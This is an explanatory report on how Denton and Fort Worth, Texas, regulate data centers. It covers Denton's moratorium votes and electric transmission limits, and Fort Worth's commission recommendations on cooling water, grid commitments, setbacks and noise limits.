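Supporters of a moratorium in Denton also began two votes short. They had four of the six votes they needed on August 4, and got all six on December 1. All seven council members wanted stricter rules for data centers, but they disagreed about whether a pause was worth several months of procedure. By December those months were over and the council had changed part of the development code. But the change had not closed a gap that city staff were warning about in how the city's electric utility, DME, takes on large customers.

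### Core Scientific

Denton's larger data center began as a bitcoin mine. Core Scientific, an Austin company, opened it in 2022 beside the city's gas-fired power plant, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*, an entry in a commercial directory of data centers. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete for payments in the cryptocurrency. When electricity becomes expensive, they can switch the computers off and lose only the income from those hours.

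In August 2024, six months after leaving bankruptcy, Core Scientific asked Denton's council to change its agreements with the city so it could use part of the site for AI. In November it asked to convert the whole site. The council unanimously approved a change to the company's power agreement and leased it another 42.9 acres for the expansion and an office complex, according to KERA News' *Goodbye, crypto; hello, AI* (2024). CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, took the converted halls under a long-term contract, according to Baxtel.

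The conversion looked attractive at the time. DME officials expected $4 billion in real estate investment and 130 to 300 jobs on the site. Core Scientific asked the city for no tax incentives, although it planned to seek some from the state. DME also argued that more customers would spread its fixed costs and help keep rates affordable for everyone. Brian Beck, who was on the council in 2024, was glad to see the city's largest crypto mine go. He expected the enclosed data center to be quieter than the outdoor mine, and he thought the city could cover a steady load with a direct contract for solar and wind power.

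A steady load is a drawback when power is scarce, because it stays on. Under the new agreement, Core Scientific gave up the option of cutting its use when prices rose and became a firm customer, which DME supplies around the clock. This matters most when the Texas grid is close to failing and ERCOT orders utilities to cut off some of their customers, as it did in the winter storm of February 2021. DME's general manager, Antonio Puente, told the council that Denton's share of such cuts would rise from 0.5% of the state total to 1%. If ERCOT ordered 10,000 MW of cuts, Denton would have to cut 100 MW instead of 50. DME can cut off Core Scientific like any other firm customer, so the extra 50 MW would not necessarily come from homes.

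A DME official told the council in 2024 that AI computing also required backup generators on the site. It is unclear whether those generators caused the excessive emissions in the state's pending case against Core Scientific. The state will decide the case, and the moratorium does not affect it.

### QumulusAI and a new council

The council approved Denton's second data center in January 2026. QumulusAI needed a specific-use permit to put the modular data center on about four acres of city land, and the planning and zoning commission had backed the request 6-0, according to the city's January 13 agenda (City of Denton, 2026). By autumn, city staff were calling construction "imminent."

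News accounts differ on what the site is for. KERA News described QumulusAI as primarily an AI cloud and infrastructure company, while The Dallas Focal's *Denton City Council Approves 90-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026) described the data center as a cryptocurrency mine. Both could be right, since the first describes the company and the second describes the building. QumulusAI plans to cool its computers with air, which fits mining somewhat better. DME told the council in 2024 that air cooling had been enough for Core Scientific's mine but would not be enough for its AI computers.

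At 20 MW, QumulusAI's project is about a twentieth the size of Core Scientific's, but it came at a more sensitive time. McPhate reported in September that residents had been voicing their views on data centers "on and off the campaign trail" since the January vote. Mayor Pro Tem Nick Stevens raised the idea of a moratorium in May. The council's membership had changed between its approval of the two data centers and its August debate on the moratorium.

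Both companies buy their power from the city and lease their land from it, so the earlier councils could have turned either one down by refusing a lease. The city would not have that option with a developer who bought private land, so Denton had more reason to settle its rules before that happened.

### A transmission system near its limit

In 2024 DME forecast that by 2044 its peak load would grow 73% and the electricity it supplies each year would grow from 1.8 million to 4.8 million megawatt-hours (MWh). Core Scientific probably accounts for most of the increase in annual supply, because a data center drawing 391 MW around the clock would use about 3.4 million MWh a year, more than the whole forecast increase.

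Denton's immediate difficulty is moving that much power. In 2024, DME modeled Core Scientific's expansion and found that it would overload parts of the transmission system. DME told the council that it had to fix those overloads before the final phase could start up. The work included two new substations on the site and a major rerouting of transmission lines, all at Core Scientific's expense. KERA News reported that DME expected to finish between 2027 and 2029, and Smith (2025) gave 2029 as the completion date.

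Given that schedule, the description of Core Scientific as "nearing full buildout" in August 2026 may have applied to its buildings but not to the lines needed to run all of them at full power, which were still years away.

At the August 4 meeting, Charlie Rosendahl, the city's director of development services, told the council that the transmission system was "already running at or near our capacity." Puente said that any new load above 75 MW "is likely beyond the capacity that we have today."

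In September, city staff reported that the system was already near its limits before the new developments connected, and that the pressure had grown since. DME had proposed $300 million in transmission projects to ERCOT that would fix the problem in 2031 at the earliest, according to The Dallas Focal. That is two years later than the last date DME gave in 2024, although the $300 million may cover more than the work for Core Scientific.

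These figures are a strong argument against another data center the size of Core Scientific's, but a weaker one against small projects. Three more projects the size of QumulusAI's would add 60 MW and stay under Puente's limit. Denton's moratorium applies to both large and small projects. The case for including small ones depends on whether the city counts their demand together, since several small contracts could use up the remaining capacity just as one large contract could.

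Puente told the council, however, that although DME had heard from a number of interested companies, there was "nothing in the queue." That could support either side of the debate, because the city had time to write rules without a pause, and a pause would not interrupt anyone's project.

### The August 4 debate

City staff had set out the legal requirements for a moratorium in a June 26 report, and by August 4 they had also outlined the new code. The code would reduce the number of districts that allow data centers and require a specific-use permit for every data center, regardless of district. It would also require studies of each project's water and wastewater needs and the use of closed-loop or free-air cooling. Free-air cooling uses outside air and needs little or no water.

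Mayor Chris Watts, Stevens, George Ferrie and a fourth member wanted to pursue the moratorium and the new code together. Suzi Rumohr, Joe Holland and Jill Jester wanted only the new code.

Public demand was a large part of the majority's case. Ferrie said a pause was "doing right by the 160-something emails I got from the community." Stevens had written on social media the day before that nearly 70% of Americans supported a moratorium on data centers. He told the council that residents had made their position clear and that he would follow it. Watts valued the public hearings that each measure required and thought pursuing both would give residents more chances to speak.

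Stevens also answered the complaint that a pause accomplishes nothing by itself. He said the council would write the rules during the pause and would not adopt one "just so that you can sit around for six months and do nothing." He and Ferrie saw the two measures as complementary, and Ferrie called them "avenues of protection."

Rumohr had heard the same residents but thought they urgently wanted "long-term, permanent, meaningful changes," and that the council should spend its meetings on those. The three opponents also cited the cumbersome process for adopting a moratorium and the statewide audit of data centers that Governor Greg Abbott had announced the day before.

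Their best argument was that a moratorium is most useful while a city lacks adequate rules, and Denton expected to have new rules before the moratorium could begin. Staff planned hearings on the new code for September 23 and October 13 and expected it to take effect on October 27, about five weeks before the council could adopt the moratorium.

Neighboring Lewisville had already shown that a council could act without a pause. It adopted its zoning limits in June, according to KERA News' *Lewisville sets ‘proactive’ limits on AI data centers before they arrive* (2026). The city had received no inquiries from data center companies at the time, but it considered its warehouse space "a prime target" for them. Unlike Lewisville, though, Denton owns an electric utility that is running out of transmission capacity.

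Watts's argument about public input was less persuasive. The new code already required two hearings of its own, so residents would have had a say with or without a pause. The emails were better evidence that people specifically wanted a pause, although there were only 160 in a city of about 140,000 people, and they came from those who care most about the subject.

### The autumn hearings

On August 18, two weeks after the 4-3 vote, the council voted unanimously to start the moratorium process, according to Community Impact's *Denton City Council starts legal process for data center moratorium*. Rumohr, Holland and Jester may not have changed their minds about the moratorium itself. The majority had already decided to pursue it and, as in Fort Worth a week earlier, a member with doubts could vote to start the process and decide on the moratorium later.

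Residents attended the first hearing on September 22. That same week, Core Scientific was interested in acquiring more land in Denton, McPhate reported. The moratorium could now affect a company's plans, whereas in August no one had been waiting to build.

Whether the moratorium would stop such an expansion depends on what the company has already filed. Denton's existing approvals protect the data center that Core Scientific is now building, but they might not protect a new project on land outside the current lease. That project would need its own applications, which the city is not accepting until at least March. If the city owns the land, the council could more simply decline to lease it.

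Staff had scheduled both the second moratorium hearing and the start of the new code for October 27. If both schedules held, the rules that the moratorium's opponents preferred would take effect just as the council finished its hearings on the moratorium.

### What became of the new code

Denton amended its development code before the December vote to require closed-loop cooling, according to The Dallas Focal, but the council may not have adopted everything staff proposed in August. On December 1, Rosendahl told the council that Denton still needed additional technical standards and study requirements. The August outline had included studies of water and wastewater needs, so either the council had left those out or staff now wanted more than the outline contained.

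It is also unclear whether the amendment kept free-air cooling as an alternative. In September, staff recommended requiring closed-loop systems for AI and high-performance computing. A rule without the free-air option would exclude the type of cooling QumulusAI plans to use, though QumulusAI already has its approval.

The specific-use permit would give the council the most control, because the council could refuse a data center that met every written standard. Denton already required this permit for at least one type of data center. In 2022 the council considered adding two types, "modular" and "warehouse," to the code (City of Denton, 2022), and QumulusAI later had to apply for a permit under the modular category. The August proposal would have extended the requirement to all data centers in all districts. It is unclear whether the council has adopted that part. If it has, every new data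 center in Denton needs a council vote, and the moratorium does little more than spare the council those votes this winter.

### The December 1 vote

Six of the seven members voted for the moratorium and none voted against it. If the council's membership had not changed since August, at least two of the three August opponents must have voted yes. It is unclear which member did not vote. The ordinance needed six votes to pass, so every yes vote was necessary, including those of the August opponents.

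Their August objections were much weaker by December. They had objected to the long procedure, but the council had now completed it, and voting no would not have recovered the time. They had wanted the council to focus on permanent rules, and it had since adopted at least one. They had also pointed to Abbott's audit, but Abbott was about to leave office. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised a statewide moratorium in January, according to The Dallas Focal's *Denton Council Unanimously Backs 90-Day Pause on New Data Centers* (2026). A member could have taken that promise as support for a local pause or as a reason to leave the matter to the state, so it probably explains less than the completed procedure and the new rule.

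Rosendahl also gave the council a reason to pause that had not been prominent in August. Denton had no process for DME to take in data center applications and, he said, "ensure that we don't overcommit ourselves to future connections." The cooling amendment does not solve this problem. A developer could meet every cooling and location requirement and still request more power than the system can deliver, and two developers could each request capacity that the system can supply to only one. If anything persuaded the August opponents that new rules alone were not enough, it was most likely this problem. But the unanimous vote on August 18 came before the September staff report, so at least some of the shift in opinion began earlier.

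### The findings and the area covered

Reports of the meeting differ on the council's reasons for the pause. The KERA report quoted by Isom's Morning Coffee attributed it to a shortage of water, electricity and other resources. The Dallas Focal cited water, wastewater and electric capacity, and inadequate development regulations, while its shorter article mentioned residents' concerns about noise and environmental harm. The council said the pause would give officials time to establish regulations to protect the public, according to FOX 4's *Denton passes 90-day moratorium on new data center developments* (2026).

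Each problem fits a different legal ground for a moratorium. Staff's clearest evidence was about electricity, which is not on the state's list of essential public facilities. Noise fits only the argument that the city needs new rules. The city would be safer against a developer's challenge if its written findings included the need for new rules as well as the shortage.

The council extended the moratorium to the areas where Denton provides water, wastewater or electric service, presumably because of the shortage of transmission capacity. A data center just outside the city limits but on DME's lines would use the same capacity as one downtown, and a moratorium that stopped at the city limits would not block it. Rosendahl had told the council in August that a moratorium must apply to a defined geographic area, and the city's utility service areas meet that requirement.

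The moratorium's effect outside the city limits is less certain. Denton generally has no zoning there, so the pause would mainly affect requests for utility service and applications to divide land into lots. A delay in getting power could be enough to stop a data center project, but a developer who planned to generate electricity on the site and get water from a well would depend less on the city's approval.

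If the council wants to extend the moratorium in March, the electricity shortage will be harder to use as a justification. State law requires evidence that the remaining problem will be solved during the extension, which could run no later than May 30, 2027, but DME does not expect its transmission projects to solve the capacity problem before 2031. The council would have a better case if it asked for time to finish the technical standards, study requirements and a process for DME to review applications, which staff could plausibly write by the end of May.

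## What did the cities study about water and electricity, and what did they find?

Denton's clearest finding was that its transmission lines were nearly at capacity. Fort Worth, which does not own an electric utility, learned more about water. Its staff estimated that a data center with closed-loop cooling would use less city water than houses on the same land. That is probably true in an average month, but the estimate leaves out the data center's power use and its water needs in the hottest weeks of summer. The Fort Worth commission could recommend little on electricity beyond conditions on tax incentives.

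### The Fort Worth commission

Council member Jeanette Martinez proposed the commission at the end of July. Nearly 50 people spoke about it on August 11, according to KERA News' *Newly formed commission set to advise Fort Worth on data center regulations*. They supported the idea but wanted every member to live in Fort Worth. The council did not require this, but it raised the number of community seats from three to five. Macy Hill cast the only vote against creating the commission. She then recused herself from the 10-0 vote to appoint its chair, Mike Slattery, because he is a professor at Texas Christian University and she sits on the university's board.

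Slattery, who directs TCU's Institute for Environmental Studies, had no vote on the commission but chose its 11 voting members. He told the Fort Worth Report that he was looking for "pragmatists." The members included Ryan Kuithe, a senior vice president at QTS Data Centers, which has a campus in far north Fort Worth, and Krista Erbe and Ambika Sharma, who had both called for a moratorium in July. Among the others were a Sierra Club officer, two engineering professors and an executive of the real estate company JLL.

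Some speakers had wanted industry and academic experts to advise the commission without voting. Resident Wesley Kirk warned the council against a majority of "industry shills." Only Kuithe works for a data center company, although real estate and engineering firms can also earn money from data center construction.

The council's rules for the commission reserved one seat for a local electricity provider and another for the Tarrant Regional Water District, but the City of Fort Worth lists no member who works for either. One member, Andrew Franko, works for Freese and Nichols, an engineering firm that helped prepare the water district's long-term supply plan. No member has a comparable link to Oncor, the company that owns the power lines.

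Academics wrote research briefs on electricity, water, land use and economic effects. Ten had signed on as partners, seven of them from TCU. The commissioners discussed the briefs at six meetings between September 4 and October 27, then made 19 recommendations: five on water, two on electricity and 12 on other subjects. The recommendations are not binding, and none calls for a moratorium. The city's summary of the final report doesn't include vote counts or dissents, so it is unclear whether Kuithe, Erbe and Sharma agreed on all 19.

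### How cooling uses water and electricity

An evaporative cooling system exposes warm water to air, and the water that evaporates carries heat away. A gallon absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat as it evaporates, so removing one megawatt of heat takes about 9,600 gallons a day, or 290,000 a month. Cooling towers need somewhat more because operators regularly drain some water to keep minerals from building up.

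In a closed-loop system, water carries heat from the servers to cooling equipment outside, releases it there and returns. Michael Webber, an engineering professor at the University of Texas at Austin, compared it to a car radiator that needs new water "maybe every decade or so," according to KERA News' *Data centers require substantial water, energy* (2026). QumulusAI's data center in Denton will instead cool its servers by blowing air past them, so it will use water only when the air is too dry.

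A closed loop still has to release its heat outdoors. Dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, do this with almost no water. An evaporative tower leaves the water in the loop but uses up a separate supply. A rule that requires a "closed loop" therefore saves much less water if it lets operators choose the equipment that releases the heat.

Using less water for cooling can take more electricity because machines have to replace the cooling that evaporation provides. A dry cooler cannot bring water below the temperature of the outside air. On a 105-degree afternoon, an operator who needs water cooler than that has to run compressors, as an air conditioner does, which adds to electricity demand when Texans are also running their air conditioners.

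Mohammad Islam, a computer engineer at the University of Texas at Arlington and one of the commission's academic partners, described the added energy use as slight in an interview with Lopez (2026) for *Data center debate needs more transparency*. KERA News reported that it can rise "sharply." Both can be right because the increase depends on the weather and how cool the servers have to stay. The KERA article also paraphrased an industry representative as saying that water-intensive cooling increases the need for electricity, when it actually reduces it.

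Generating the extra electricity for data centers may use water elsewhere. Gas, coal and nuclear plants need water for cooling, and power production accounts for about 5% of the state's water use, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain*. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin therefore count water use at power plants as well as at data centers, but Fort Worth's estimates cover only water supplied by the city.

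### Fort Worth's 100-acre example

In her June presentation, McEachern compared three ways of developing 100 acres. The table also scales her figures to 187 acres, the size of the Black Mountain site whose plan the council approved in August.

| Average gallons a month | 100 acres | 187 acres |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, closed-loop cooling | 300,000 to 1 million | 561,000 to 1.87 million |
| Data center, evaporative cooling | 4 to 6 million | 7.5 to 11.2 million |
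| Single-family homes | 2 million | 3.7 million |

All of these amounts are small compared with the 6.5 billion gallons Fort Worth's customers use in an average month. The highest figure in the table is less than 0.2% of that total, and the highest closed-loop figure is about 0.03%.

The 187-acre column is based on the assumptions that water use grows in proportion to land and that Black Mountain would build as densely as the data center in the city's example. Neither is safe, because cooling needs depend on electricity use, not acreage. Four to six million gallons a month would cool a data center running steadily at only about 14 to 21 MW. Core Scientific's data center in Denton will draw up to 391 MW on 79 acres. If it were cooled entirely by evaporation, it would use about 3.75 million gallons a *day*.

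McEachern's slides include no power figure for the 100-acre example. The city may have based the example on older data centers, which use less power per acre, or on cooling systems that evaporate water only in hot weather.

A Microsoft project in Medina County, west of San Antonio, also shows that acreage is a poor guide to water use. Microsoft agreed to cut its planned water use there by 85%, or 150,000 gallons a day, by giving up evaporative cooling, KERA News reported. So the original plan must have called for about 176,000 gallons a day, or 5.3 million a month. That is within Fort Worth's range for a 100-acre site with evaporative cooling, but Microsoft's site covers 1,500 acres.

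Opponents of Black Mountain have used much higher figures than the city. Action Network's campaign page *Stop Data Centers in Fort Worth Neighborhoods* puts the water needs of data centers like Black Mountain's at "millions of gallons per day" and the power demand of Black Mountain's at over 100 MW. If a 100 MW data center used evaporative cooling around the clock, evaporation alone would use just under a million gallons a day, so the campaign's water figure would require a data center of more than 200 MW. Black Mountain has since said it will use a closed-loop system. If it does, and the system releases heat without evaporation, the campaign's water figure is far too high.

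Islam told Lopez that some data centers advertised as using very little water use most of it in one or two months of the year. Such a data center might appear to use a tenth as much water as an older one when its use is averaged over 12 months, but place the same demand on the water system in summer.

The city's numbers can illustrate his point. A closed-loop data center at the top of the range averages a million gallons a month, or 12 million a year. If it used all 12 million in July and August, it would need 6 million gallons a month, as much as the city's highest average for evaporative cooling. The homes in the comparison would also use more water in summer, but probably not six times their average. A utility has to build its pipes and pumps for the hottest days, so a monthly average is the wrong measure of strain on the system.

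Islam also thought that opponents exaggerated, and he rejected the idea that data centers alone would cause a drought.

### Denton's figures

Denton's staff estimated for the council on August 4 that a closed-loop system can take 3 to 5 million gallons to fill and another 60,000 to 100,000 gallons each year after that, according to KERA News. The yearly amount is 2% of the initial fill. If the operator also replaced all the water once a decade, as Webber suggested, total use would average 30,000 to 50,000 gallons a month.

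Even Denton's higher average is only a sixth of the lowest closed-loop figure in Fort Worth's example. The cities were probably measuring different things. Denton's figures appear to cover only the water in the loop, while Fort Worth estimated water use for a whole site, which could include restrooms, landscaping and some evaporative cooling on hot days. It is also unclear whether Denton's staff were describing Core Scientific's system or closed-loop systems in general.

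The staff's ranges for evaporative cooling are much wider. Direct systems, which blow air through wet material and then over the servers, use 3.6 million to 1.6 billion gallons. Indirect systems, which keep the moist air away from the servers, use 151.9 million to 4.9 billion gallons. The article gives no period for these amounts, but they are presumably yearly totals, like the closed-loop figure beside them.

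The staff did not adjust the ranges for the size of the data center. If evaporation removed all the heat all year, 3.6 million gallons would cool about 1 MW, and 4.9 billion would cool about 1,400 MW. The differences between the ranges may therefore reflect building size more than cooling method. Without figures in gallons per megawatt, the ranges cannot show that indirect cooling uses more water than direct cooling in the same building, or how much water a closed loop would save at a particular site.

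### The August 11 rule and the water recommendations

Fort Worth adopted its main water rule, the closed-loop requirement of August 11, before the commission was functioning. The rule does not apply to data centers already operating. Islam said converting one is expensive because the operator may have to shut it down or replace major systems, though he thought the industry could afford it better than most water users.

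The rule comes with a wastewater permit because operators eventually have to drain the water in a closed loop. They commonly add chemicals to the water to prevent corrosion, and draining a loop the size of those in Denton's estimate would send millions of gallons to the sewer. Under the permit, the city can require operators to disclose chemicals, plan for spills, limit discharges and allow inspections.

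The commission's first water recommendation would tighten the cooling rule by requiring closed-loop technology that is also non-evaporative, which would rule out a closed loop connected to an evaporative tower. The commission made an exception for adiabatic cooling, which uses evaporating water to cool the incoming air on hot days. An operator could use it only with water stored on site, and could not ask the utility for extra capacity to supply it.

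This exception addresses much of Islam's complaint about summer peaks, because an operator could fill a tank slowly in spring and use the water in August, when demand for water is highest. This would work only if the tank were large enough to last through a heat wave, or if the city limited how quickly the operator could refill it.

Three of the other water recommendations continue what Fort Worth already does. The city would keep requiring a statement of each project's effect on the water supply before approving water service or an incentive. The utility would keep reviewing projects and setting conditions of service to protect supplies for everyone else. It would also consider reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, case by case. QTS already uses reclaimed water at its Fort Worth campus. These practices have some effect because the utility charges developers for the daily capacity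 they reserve. Islam was worried that companies were reserving very large amounts.

The fifth recommendation, which is new, would have data centers measure different uses of water separately and report the results for each site. The city would publish combined, non-confidential figures where the law allows. The public now has to rely mostly on company statements. A QTS executive told KERA News that the company uses less water in a month than five households. Even at 10,000 gallons per household, that would be less than 50,000 gallons a month, far below the city's lowest estimate for a 100-acre closed-loop data center. With separate meters, the city could check whether QTS is unusually efficient or the city's estimate is too high.

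Combined figures may not satisfy residents who want to know about a particular campus. Yearly totals, like averages, would not show the summer peak, so the city would need to publish monthly or daily figures.

The commission also wants companies to report the water they consume locally separately from the water they pledge to replenish. CyrusOne, which plans a data center in the Fort Worth area, has a program to replenish local supplies with 20% of the water it draws, which it began in Chandler, Arizona. Water returned in Arizona doesn't add to Fort Worth's supply, so subtracting it from the company's use in Texas would be misleading.

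### The region's water in 50 years

The Tarrant Regional Water District, Fort Worth's only source of raw water, gives priority by contract to Fort Worth, Arlington, Mansfield and the Trinity River Authority. The State Water Plan forecasts that the district will need more water over the next 50 years for its existing and proposed customers. The district's projects include a $2.3 billion pipeline. The district is also designing two projects to reuse treated wastewater, at Mary's Creek and Cedar Creek Reservoir, and expects to start construction within five years.

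The Tarrant Regional Water District is also studying more distant supplies. Its *Integrated Water Supply Plan Update* (2025) includes cost estimates for the proposed Marvin Nichols reservoir in northeast Texas, water from the Toledo Bend reservoir on the Louisiana border, groundwater, and purchases from Lake Palestine.

The state has not worked out how much of this water data centers will need. *Texas green-lights water plan lacking data center forecasts* (Webb, 2026) reports that the Texas Water Development Board approved a plan in July 2026 that will probably still lack those forecasts when the state finalizes it in 2027. The plan had none when the board presented it to a Texas House committee in August, according to *Texas lawmakers are still trying to figure out how much water* (Corning, 2026). Fort Worth can reasonably argue that closed-loop cooling fits the region's long-range planning,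 but it cannot use the state plan to show that the region will have enough water for the data centers developers want to build.

Outside estimates of water use vary too much to fill the gap. *Thirsty Data*, from the Texas research center HARC, estimates that the state's data centers now use 25 billion gallons a year, about what Fort Worth's customers use in four months. For 2030, it estimates between 29 billion and 161 billion gallons. The range is so wide partly because a good water forecast requires a stable power forecast, and ERCOT cut its forecast of data center power demand in 2030 from 77,965 MW to 22,175 MW.

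### What Fort Worth could do about electricity

The commission's two electricity recommendations apply only to developers who ask the city for incentives. Applicants with large power needs would fill out a standard technical fact sheet, with more detail for bigger projects. The city would also tie its incentives to commitments about the grid that it could verify and that would be subject to review by regulators.

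Their scope is narrow because the state, not the city, controls connections to the grid. But an incentive agreement is a contract, so a developer can accept conditions in it that the city cannot impose by ordinance. Council member Michael Crain took this approach to water in March, saying he would support Edged's tax abatement if, among other conditions, the company stayed within the limits in its approved water studies, according to KERA News' *‘Enough concern today’* (2026).

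The city's summary does not define the grid commitments, but they may involve data centers slowing down their computers to help the grid. Islam said in his interview that data centers can change their demand quickly, which could make them useful to the grid, but that slowing down does not make financial sense for them. A tax abatement could give an operator a reason to do it. City staff had proposed a more modest condition in June, requiring developers to make substantial progress toward an ERCOT connection before the council gave final consideration to an incentive.

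A developer who does not want an incentive can ignore all of this. *Fort Worth's Data Center Test* (Chernicoff, 2026), an article for the data center industry, lists grid accountability among the proposals that could make compatibility with neighbors a measurable requirement. On August 11, the city began requiring proof of grid approval, even from developers without incentives, but it is only checking a decision that the state has already made, so "requirement" is too strong a word for electricity.

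Fort Worth has even less control over power that a data center generates for itself. Islam worried that the state's pause on new grid connections would encourage developers to build gas plants beside their data centers. Black Mountain's chief executive, Rhett Bennett, said in March that the company would not build one. KERA News did find state permits that allow the company to operate generators and power plants in several counties, including Tarrant, but they do not show that it plans a plant at the Fort Worth site. If the company did plan one there, the TCEQ would decide on the air permit.

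KERA News also reported that Edged's data center would have its own substation and that this would reduce its need for grid power. But a substation changes the voltage of electricity and does not generate any, so it would not reduce the data center's demand.

Denton can get similar commitments without a tax incentive, as it did from Core Scientific, because it sells the electricity.

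## What did Fort Worth's study find about noise, distance from homes and tax revenue?

The Fort Worth commission recommended keeping data centers at least 350 feet from homes, seven times the current minimum beside houses, and writing noise rules specifically for data centers. The city's summary of the commission's report does not include a decibel limit, and the commission wanted the city to study low-frequency noise at existing data centers. The commission mostly endorsed the way Fort Worth already judges tax incentives. Data centers paid the city more than $83 million in property tax over five years, but the city has not subtracted its own costs from that figure.

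### The standards at three stages

Under the industrial rules that data centers now follow, the 50-foot minimum applies only beside one- and two-family houses. Next to apartments, a data center can stand 5 feet from the side lot line and 10 feet from the rear lot line. The table compares the current rules, as the City of Fort Worth lists them, with the staff proposals McEachern presented in June and the commission's November recommendations.

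| Subject | In force in 2026 | Staff proposal, June 2 | Commission, November 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings' distance from homes | 50 feet beside one- and two-family houses, as little as 5 beside apartments | 250 feet from any residential district or use | 350 feet, more for taller buildings |
| Standby generators | No data center standard | 300 feet from homes, fully screened | Supports the June standards |
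| Maximum height | 55 feet in light industrial districts, 120 feet in medium and heavy | No change | No new maximum listed |
| Permitted districts | Light, medium and heavy industrial | No change | No change listed |
| Noise | Industrial districts exempt from maximum sound levels | No more than 5 decibels above the earlier background level | Standards for assessment, performance, verification and enforcement |
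| Outdoor lighting | No light may reach homes from within 150 feet of a residential district; fixtures up to 20 feet high | Same rule near homes outside residential districts | Keep the standard, add plan review and field checks |
| Cryptocurrency mining | No ban | Ban as a primary use | Not listed |

Only the first column is law, since the council has not voted on the other two.

According to the city's summary, the recommendations would not narrow the list of districts, which the zoning commissioners had thought too broad, or require a specific-use permit. The commission wanted the city to prepare a "community context profile" for each proposed data center. Where a developer can build by right, the profile would inform residents but would not give the council a vote on the project.

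The proposed ban on cryptocurrency mining also remains undecided. Fort Worth's zoning code defines a data center as a building for computers used mainly for data or transaction processing, which could include a bitcoin mine. The staff's proposal would ban mining only as a primary use, so a data center could presumably still mine as a secondary use. The commission supported the June standards "for protecting nearby residential areas," but it is unclear whether it meant to include the ban.

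Fort Worth's strict lighting rule allows zero foot-candles (a measure of the light falling on a surface) on the residential side, but it applies only to lights within 150 feet of a residential district. If buildings had to be 350 feet away, the rule would not cover the lights on their walls and would mainly govern parking lots and driveways. The council could cover the wall lights by applying the standard to the whole site.

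### What more distance would do

Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Moving a noisy machine from 50 to 250 feet away would cut its sound by about 14 decibels, which most people would hear as less than half as loud. Moving it from 250 to 350 feet would cut another 3 decibels, a change that people barely notice. The 250 feet in the staff's draft would therefore already provide most of the noise reduction. The drop would be smaller near a large data center, where the sound comes from fans spread over hundreds of feet of roof rather than from a single small source.

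The extra 100 feet would do more for the view. A 70-foot building looks considerably smaller from 350 feet than from 250, and the commission's increase in distance for taller buildings would help preserve that effect. The city's summary gives no formula for the increase and no measurements to support the choice of 350 feet, although the commission had an academic brief on the subject.

Height also affects noise, because sound from rooftop equipment can pass over walls and fences that would block it at ground level. The staff's draft would have required an acoustic barrier 1.5 times as high as the rooftop cooling equipment it surrounded. For outdoor equipment on the ground, it would have required a masonry wall at least 10 feet high or one foot higher than the equipment, whichever was greater, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. It also called for a continuous row of evergreens, which can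 hide a building but blocks very little sound if it is only one tree deep.

The commission would measure the 350 feet to "sensitive receptors," a term that planners often use for schools and hospitals as well as homes. The council's definition of the term could matter as much as the distance. A definition limited to homes would again leave out businesses such as Weston Gardens.

### Why data center noise is hard to regulate

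Most noise ordinances suit sounds that come and go, like a party or a barking dog, but data center fans run day and night. In Prince William County, Virginia, which has many data centers, the county's consultant Nelson Acoustical (2025) described industrial noise as nearly constant and often louder at night because of the weather. Traffic noise near the same homes varied by about 10 decibels, fading through the night and beginning to rise again at 5 a.m. A data center that is hard to hear at noon can therefore be obvious at 3 a.m., even if it gets no louder.

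On an earlier visit, Nelson Acoustical found data center noise mixed with traffic noise in one neighborhood and could not always tell them apart, so an inspector who takes one reading may not be able to either. The firm also detected tones from two machines running at almost the same speed, most likely at a site with cooling towers a mile away. It thought such tones could become audible and annoying with more machines or in different weather. This suggests that no practical distance from homes can replace a limit on noise.

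Another problem is that noise is usually measured in A-weighted decibels (dBA), which discount deep sounds because the ear is less sensitive to them. At 63 hertz, a low hum, the discount is about 26 decibels, so a 70-decibel hum counts as only 44 dBA. A C-weighted reading of the same hum would be about 69. Deep sound also passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, so the hum may be what a resident notices most indoors.

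*The hum next door*, an article by the real estate brokerage Kidder Mathews, describes how a data center can meet an A-weighted noise limit while its neighbors hear a constant hum. It reports that some places are turning to C-weighted limits or to octave-band limits, which set a separate maximum for each range of pitch, and combining them with 300 to 400 feet between the equipment and residential areas. Fort Worth's 350 feet would be in the middle of that range, but the staff's noise limit was in dBA, which is A-weighted.

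Backup generators are loud but rarely run. Operators have to test them, and the staff's draft would have limited tests to weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. It exempted emergency use, so during a long blackout neighbors could hear every generator on a campus at once, possibly with their windows open because the air conditioning was off.

### The 5-decibel limit

Under the staff's proposal, a developer would measure the background noise at the property line for 72 hours before building. The data center could then raise that level by no more than 5 dBA. If it exceeded the limit, the owner would have to pay for changes to reduce the noise.

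A limit tied to background noise is stricter in quiet places than in loud ones. *Set Permissible Noise Levels*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, recommends the lowest possible limits and cites Divide County, North Dakota, as having the strictest, at 50 dBA by day and 45 at night. In a Fort Worth neighborhood with a nighttime background of 35 dBA, the staff's limit would be 40, stricter than Divide County's. Beside a highway with a background of 50, it would be 55.

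The result also depends on how the city uses the 72 hours of readings. Suppose traffic produces 55 dBA for 16 hours a day and 45 dBA for the other eight. The day's sound energy would average about 53 dBA, and a limit based on that average would allow 58 dBA at all hours. At night that is 13 decibels above the background, and neighbors would hear it as more than twice as loud as the background. Separate limits for day and night would avoid this, but the staff's summary does not include them.

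Clusters of data centers could raise the noise limit over time. If a second developer measures the background after the first data center opens, the first one's noise becomes part of the baseline. Each project could then add 5 decibels without breaking the rule. The commission wanted the city's 2050 comprehensive plan, or a related environmental plan, to address the cumulative burden on neighborhoods, but the limit could still rise unless the noise ordinance also set a fixed baseline.

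The draft also left unclear which projects would need a study. It required one "within 250 feet of residential," the same minimum distance it set between buildings and homes. If the city measured from the building, almost no data center that obeyed the distance rule would need a study, and none would if the building distance were 350 feet and the study distance stayed at 250. If the city measured from the edge of the site, campuses that border a neighborhood would need a study, but one that begins 300 feet away would not.

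### Enforcement and the pilot study

Residents doubted that the city would enforce the limit. About 300 people came to the city's open house on June 30, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *‘Half-measures’: Residents push Fort Worth for stronger data center rules*. One of them, Will Wells, said a noise fine would hurt an ordinary resident but would be a cost of doing business for a large company. Fort Worth caps noise fines at $500, but fines for gas well drilling, which the city regulates in a separate part of its code, can reach $2,000 a day.

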